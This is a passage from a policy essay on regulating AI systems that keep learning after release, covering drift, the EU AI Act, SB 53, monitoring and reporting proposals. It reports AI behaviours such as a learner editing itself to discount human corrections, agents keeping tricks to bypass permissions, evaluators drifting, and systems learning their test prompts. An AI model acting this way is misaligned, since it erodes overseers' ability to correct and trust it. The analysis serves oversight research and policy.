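Chaos is less of a problem for estimating the total. A company could predict that about five copies in 1,000 will go wrong without knowing which five, much as climate is easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Someone would still have to notice the individual failures to help the five customers affected.

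No one knows how common these obstacles are in practice. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems to avoid them, for example with updates that shrink differences between copies, or a cap on how much a copy can learn before someone checks it. They also suggest circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. Reversing learning may be difficult, however. In a preliminary experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), restoring an agent's original description of itself barely moved its behaviour back towards the starting point. This is probably because the agent still had 50 memories from the period in between, so an operator should also return the memory to its earlier state.

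### Would a fixed system be safer?

*Position*, published in June 2026, argues against turning off an agent's learning to prevent harm, because "fixed policies are not a viably safer alternative". It claims that the world is too complicated for most systems to master before release. The world also keeps changing: the system's own actions alter it, outside conditions shift, people revise their goals and new situations arise. The paper therefore recommends that a system keep learning after release if it still receives a reliable reward signal, except on problems it has fully solved, such as checkers.

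The paper's own experiment uses a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. An agent that kept learning continued to swing the pendulum upright, while frozen copies of it failed as the friction increased. When the joint didn't rust, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. The paper also cites Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders has learned from live results since 2021. The system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened waits for riders.

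These examples show that a fixed policy can become less effective, but neither measures harm. In the pendulum task, a fall hurts nobody, and the reward measures exactly what the researchers care about. SafeCoEvo is better evidence for the paper's position, because the version that learned had half as many unsafe outcomes as the fixed one. The refund experiment is evidence against it, because learning from a steady reward signal, customer ratings, made the agent less safe. On the Enron emails, too, the agents with memory did worse than the one without.

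Learning does not reliably make an agent more useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that an agent reached 43.2% accuracy when it repeatedly rewrote its memory into general lessons, compared with 76.6% when it kept the raw records of its past attempts.

Good results seem to depend on whether the feedback measures harm. SafeCoEvo's feedback did, and the customer ratings did not. *Position* limits its argument to systems with a trustworthy signal, but its examples of reliable feedback include clicks, revenue and accepted suggestions. A company can measure all of these accurately without learning whether anyone was harmed. The claim that fixed policies are no safer is therefore too general.

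A company also has options besides letting the whole system learn or freezing all of it. It can keep the main model fixed and let only the safety system adapt, as Cheng and colleagues did. It can also run a frozen copy in the background, as the maker of a medical scan reader could, and stop the learning if the learning version's running total of harm rises faster than the frozen copy's.

*Position* warns that average reward can mislead when some failures are permanent. It suggests deviation regret, which measures an agent's performance in the situations it actually encounters. An agent that has already caused a disaster could score well on deviation regret, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

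### When a system changes how it learns or how it is judged

Regret bounds assume that the learner follows a known update rule. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) point out in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that these bounds may no longer hold if the system can rewrite the rule. They imagine a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits itself to give corrections less weight. It still performs well and runs its updates, but corrections have less and less effect.

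The cumulative harm from a fault depends on how quickly corrections reduce it. If a fault causes 64 harms in its first week and corrections halve the weekly rate, the total will be 128. If corrections cut the rate by only a tenth each week, the total will be 640. A test in the first week would not show this difference, because both systems cause 64 harms that week.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment in which they trained one model up to a set limit and another well past it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the same batch of corrections improved the first by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44. This is weak evidence, because the difference is much smaller than the variation they report and neither model could change its own learning rule. Their proposed test is more useful. It gives the system a standard set of corrections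 at regular intervals and measures how much its behaviour changes. If a self-edit makes the system too hard to correct, a gatekeeper that the system cannot modify should reject it.

A system might also change the evaluator that decides which updates to keep. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls this evaluator drift. If the system revises its evaluator using outputs that the evaluator already approved, any blind spots may grow. Suppose the true rate of harm is 10 per 1,000 tasks and the evaluator detects 80% of harms, so it records 8. A year later the true rate is 20, but the evaluator detects only 20% of harms and records 4. Recorded harm would have fallen by half even though actual harm had doubled.

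The operator can guard against this by keeping the original evaluator and using it to score a sample of work from every later version. People should also check some of that work, since the evaluator may miss new kinds of harm. It can also be biased from the start. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks but doesn't penalize permission violations will keep selecting agents that commit them.

Gong and colleagues add that harm can spread from one system to others built from it. If an agent saves a trick for getting around permissions and a developer trains another model on the agent's work, the new model may learn the trick too. Deleting the trick from the agent would not remove it from the new model, and measuring only the agent's harm would miss any harm the new model does. Developers therefore need to record which memories, skills and training data each system inherited, so that they can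 find every system with the same fault.

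## What the law asks of systems that change after release

The EU's lawmakers expected some AI systems to keep changing. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Some changes oblige a company to repeat its safety assessment, but it is hard to decide which ones.

### Which changes need a new assessment

Among AI systems that companies may sell, the Act regulates high-risk ones most strictly. These include many medical devices and software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first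 assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper from a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

Under Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, automatic changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial and need no new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the provider of a hiring tool normally does the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve the plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that defines it broadly will rarely need a second one.

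Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns from later. For example, if a hiring tool ranks older applicants low, recruiters interview fewer of them, and the tool then learns from records that contain fewer successful older applicants.

Once the system is on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Serious incidents are deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider usually has 15 days to report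 after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The duties to monitor and report concern only high-risk systems, so they will presumably have little effect before those dates. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

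Older systems get a further exemption. If a company first sells a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after "significant changes" in its design, or from August 2030 if it is meant for public authorities. The amendments do not specify whether weekly learning counts as a design change. If it doesn't, a tool could change its behavior considerably and remain exempt.

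### A hiring tool that learns every week

Suppose a provider starts selling a new hiring tool in January 2028. Each week the tool ranks 10,000 job applications for a group of shops, including 2,000 applications from people over 50. At first it shortlists 20% of applicants in every age group. It retrains weekly on the shops' choices of whom to interview. The provider's documentation allows this retraining as long as the tool shortlists at least 16% of applicants over 50. CERRE's analysis of a similar tool suggests how the law would apply here.

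| Change | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly retraining that keeps the over-50s' rate at 16% or more | No | The provider planned for it |
| Weekly retraining that lowers their rate to 15% | Probably | The result is outside the planned limits |
| The provider adds analysis of video interviews | Probably | The new function brings new risks |
| A shop uses the tool to choose staff for promotion | Probably | The purpose is different, and the shop may itself become the provider |
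| A shop changes the cut-off score in the tool's settings | Unclear | The risks may change although the code has not |
| The provider replaces the underlying language model | Depends | The first assessment may or may not have covered this |

Now suppose a feedback loop lowers the over-50s' rate by 0.08 percentage points each week, while the rate for everyone else stays at 20%. In week $k$, the tool shortlists $1.6k$ fewer people over 50 than the original version would have. After 50 weeks their rate is exactly 16%, and the total number of lost places is

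$$1.6\,(1+2+\cdots+50)=2{,}040$$

The tool has never broken its limit, so its cumulative violation is zero. Its regret against the first version is 2,040 shortlist places, and none of the 50 updates needed a new assessment.

A careful provider would notice the trend, because it has a duty to monitor the tool and deal with feedback loops. But the Act does not require it to add up the lost places, and a rejected applicant can't see the trend. If the trend amounts to unlawful age discrimination, it could count as a serious incident only once somebody has found it.

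CERRE suggests that, as a backstop, regulators periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it warns that this would burden companies. Such a check would catch gradual decline like bio-creep in medical algorithms. After 25 weeks, it would show that the over-50s' rate was 18% and that 520 places had been lost, about a quarter of the eventual total. The check seems worth the burden, since the provider needs only the original version and a sample of recent applications.

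An update to one system can also cause harm through another. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may then work less well, because its makers tested it with the old estimates. Neither company has made a substantial modification, and the alarm's records would show a rise in harm but no new version. Each company should therefore log the versions of the systems that feed into its own.

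The rules for testing on real people are similarly unclear. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A provider of a high-risk system can run such tests under Article 60 if it registers a plan, accepts oversight and gets participants' informed consent. But CERRE notes that an A/B test inside a product already on sale could count either as research on a new version or as the release of a modified system. General-purpose models have no equivalent route, so these safeguards would not have covered OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o update.

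### Updates to general-purpose models

The idea of a substantial modification does not fit general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT well, because no initial assessment defines their purpose. Their developers have separate duties under the Act and can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they meet those duties. According to European Parliament Research, signing does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

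Under the code, the developer of a model that poses systemic risk gives the EU's AI Office a report on why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has grounds to think that something has materially undermined this justification, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

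This should work for a company that makes a few large updates a year. If a model learns a little from every conversation, each change may be too small to be material, and the accumulated effect would appear only in the six-monthly report. A company that releases a version every five hours, as Cursor has done, would release about 876 versions between reports.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. They decide how much modification is substantial and explain this in their published safety framework. A developer whose model learns continuously therefore has considerable freedom over when to report.

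SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) warns that thresholds like this will become less reliable if models gain abilities through use. There could eventually be at least as many models as users, and two models that started out identical could pose very different risks.

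The federal government's approach depends on a release date. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days of early access is useful for a model that stays the same for months. But if a company released a version every five hours, the government's copy would be 144 versions behind after 30 days. And if the company held back each version for 30 days, it could no longer train on users' reactions to its current model.

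### Why incident reports do not add up to a total

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sixty deaths in separate incidents would not meet that definition, even if their causes were similar. The flattery in GPT-4o would probably not have been reportable either.

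A lower reporting threshold would not help regulators with the hiring tool. It would require up to 2,040 reports a year, but nobody could write them because nobody can tell which applicants lost a place through the feedback loop. The harm becomes visible only when someone compares the tool's choices with an earlier version's across thousands of people.

Incident reports work best for rare, serious events, where investigators can learn the cause from one case. They are a poor measure of a system's safety because, like US crash reports for driverless cars, they leave out exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Regulators need both incident reports and exposure data, but most reporting rules so far require only the reports.

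### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

In June 2026 NIST, the US agency for technical standards, announced a proof by one of its scientists as a reason to monitor AI systems continuously. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. NIST summarizes the proof as showing that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests, can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. Vassilev therefore recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against what they find, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

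Vassilev's proof concerns deliberate attacks through prompts. It does not cover systems that drift as they learn, or harm to ordinary users. It also seems to establish less than the announcement suggests. In the proof, a checker cannot verify the fact that every program able to output a certain prompt is longer than a certain length. A filter doesn't need to know this to recognise the prompt as harmful. A filter could also stop every attack by blocking every request, but that would make the system useless.

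The recommendation is still sensible because attackers keep finding ways past defenses. Vassilev cites research in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Test results can therefore go out of date even for a system that doesn't change.

Adding a guardrail also changes the system. CERRE lists changes to filters and safety thresholds among those that may affect compliance with the AI Act, so an urgent security fix could in theory require a new assessment. Guidance from the Commission should rule this out but still require the provider to record the fix as a new version.

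### Limits on drift

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes several ways to regulate a system that learns, but concedes that none is fully developed. One is to limit how far the system may change from the version that evaluators tested, and to require a new evaluation if it exceeds that limit.

How often a model gives harmful answers to a standard set of prompts is a better measure of change than the distance between its old and new weights. The distance is simple to calculate but not very informative, because a small change in the weights could stop a model refusing dangerous requests. Suppose a model gave harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts when evaluators tested it, and the limit is twice that rate. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a doubling needs about 8,000 prompts. This costs little if software grades the answers,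 but at $2 for each human review, weekly checks would cost about $830,000 a year. If the 52 checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is also about 93%, so a regulator would need a stricter test or a second check before acting.

A company could train on the test prompts, and a learning system could pick them up unintentionally. Barez warns that evaluation can become part of what such a system learns from. An outside evaluator should keep the prompts secret, replace some of them regularly, and test a copy that has its learning switched off. Using test prompts also protects privacy, because the evaluator does not need real conversations. But the evaluator does need access to the current model, which is difficult if each customer has a separate copy on its own computers.

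A drift limit should restrict only changes for the worse. The safety system in SafeCoEvo moved a long way from its starting point and halved the number of unsafe outcomes. To prevent bio-creep, in which small declines add up over successive updates, the regulator should also keep the original version as a baseline after each new evaluation.

Barez would eventually like to check the model's internal workings too. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update and perhaps spot a problem before the behaviour changed. No one has tools that can do this reliably for a model that keeps learning.

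### Update logs

A log of what the system learned, and when, would let investigators trace a harm to its cause. It could also help settle who is responsible. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer whose model does not discriminate by race, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. Without a log, a court might not be able to tell which of them caused the change.

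Keeping the log is cheap, but it may contain a lot of private information, because a full record of what a chatbot learned from its users includes their conversations. A company could keep the conversations for a short time and the rest of the log for years: the date of each update, the type and amount of data, the test results, and the number of people who used that version. It could also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each entry, a short code that would no longer match if someone later altered the entry. This would not stop the company from making a false entry in the first place.

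The law already requires parts of this. Under the AI Act, a provider's technical documentation must describe the changes it makes to a high-risk system over its lifetime, and the system must log events automatically. But in some cases a provider may delete those logs after six months, which is too soon to add up a year of harm. The European Union's 2026 amendments let the AI Office order a company to keep the data the office needs to check compliance. This power covers the systems the office supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

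The amendments also let providers, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, so they should first work out how many people it harmed.

### Expiry dates for evaluations

An evaluation could also expire automatically. A date is easy to enforce, but six months means one version at some companies and hundreds at others. The expiry should depend on how quickly harm could build up. Suppose a system handles $n$ interactions a week and its harm rate could rise by at most $g$ each week. After $T$ weeks, the extra harm is at most about $ngT^2/2$. If the regulator will accept no more than $B$ extra harms before the next evaluation, the current one should expire after

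$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2B}{ng}}$$

If a system handles a million interactions a week, its harm rate could rise by one per million each week, and the allowance is 50 harms, an evaluation stays valid for 10 weeks. It stays valid for one week at 100 million interactions a week and for 100 weeks at 10,000, which spares small companies most of the cost. A company might understate its usage to delay its next evaluation, so the regulator should check the reported usage against billing or server records.

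The weak point is $g$, which nobody knows in advance. The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds was stable for 60 rounds before its safety collapsed, so an estimate of $g$ from its first 50 rounds would have been far too low. An expiry date therefore needs a second trigger, such as a serious incident or a sudden rise in complaints, that makes the evaluation expire early.

### Continuous certification

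Under continuous certification, a regulator would monitor the system's behaviour in near real time, and approval would last only while that behaviour stayed acceptable. This would shorten detection delay more than any other proposal, but it would also be the most expensive. A government with a live view of people's conversations could also do a different kind of harm.

The company could count the harms itself and send the regulator only totals, so the regulator would not need to see the conversations. But the company could then choose a lenient grader, one that misses many harmful conversations. To check the grader, the regulator could have testers hold harmful conversations with the system without telling the company which ones they were. If the grader flagged 120 of 200 such conversations, it would be finding about 60% of harms of that type, and a reported total of 300 would suggest about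 500 real ones, assuming no false alarms.

Sometimes no single company has all the data. The provider of the hiring tool knows how it ranked each applicant, but only the shops know whom they hired and how those people did in the job. Wilf-Townsend adds that people may run copies of a model on their own computers, where monitoring would be much more intrusive. For these copies, regulators may have to limit what a developer allows the model to learn instead of monitoring each copy.

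### Whether it is too early to make rules

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, argues that locking in safety rules now would be a mistake, because nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year. Most proposed rules assume a distinct point between training and release, which may stop being meaningful once models learn every day. Delaying a release would also hurt companies more, since a model held in the laboratory for four months misses four months of learning from users. If governments insist on safety checks, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections.

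Goemans, Altman and colleagues answer a similar objection in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*. They accept that many alternatives to testing models before release face legal and technical obstacles, and that some may become box-ticking exercises. But they argue that governments should prepare now, because governments that wait until the present approach has clearly failed will have nothing to replace it with.

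Patel is right about detailed technical rules. A limit on changes to the weights, for example, would be useless for an agent that learns through its notes. But the objection is much weaker against a duty to count, because a regulator will want to know how many people used a system and how many it harmed, however the system learns. Systems that change every few weeks, or every few hours, are also already in use. Governments could require the counts now and set limits later, when they have some evidence about which limits are realistic.

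### A quarterly filing

A short filing every three months could provide those counts. Here is one for the invented hiring tool in its third quarter. The feedback loop continues as before, and a separate fault in version 33 makes the tool discard some applications unread, for which the limit is zero. (To save space, the table groups the weekly versions. A real filing would list each one.)

| Versions | Applications ranked | Shortlist places lost by over-50s, against version 0 | Applications discarded unread | Days from start of fault to discovery |
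|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–30 | 40,000 | 182 | 0 | – |
| 31–34 | 40,000 | 208 | 90 | 12 |
| 35–39 | 50,000 | 296 | 0 | – |
| This quarter | 130,000 | 686 | 90 | 12 |
| Since release | 390,000 | 1,248 | 90 | 12 |

Version 0 is the one the provider assessed before release. The two kinds of harm have separate columns because they differ in severity. The 90 discarded applications are violations. The number of lost places is within the documented limit but has risen every week since release.

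Most of this information should already exist under the AI Act. The number of applications can come from the automatic logs, the list of versions from the technical documentation, and the harms from post-market monitoring. The provider would have two new tasks, running version 0 on a sample of current applications and recording when each fault began as well as when staff found it. It should also state how many harms its checks are likely to miss, because otherwise a company that looks less carefully will report better figures.

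The European Commission could introduce such a filing without a new law. The 2026 amendments require it to publish guidance on post-market monitoring by 2 September 2027, with a voluntary template that could include this table. Developers of general-purpose models could add the same figures to their six-monthly reports under the code of practice. In California, the largest developers already send the state summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Extending those summaries to cover harm to the public would probably take an amendment to SB 53.

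Companies will object that the filings could reveal to competitors how many customers they have and how often they update their systems. The regulator could keep the figures for each version confidential and publish only the quarterly totals and rates. It should still give independent researchers access to the full tables, since pooled figures can hide a bad version.
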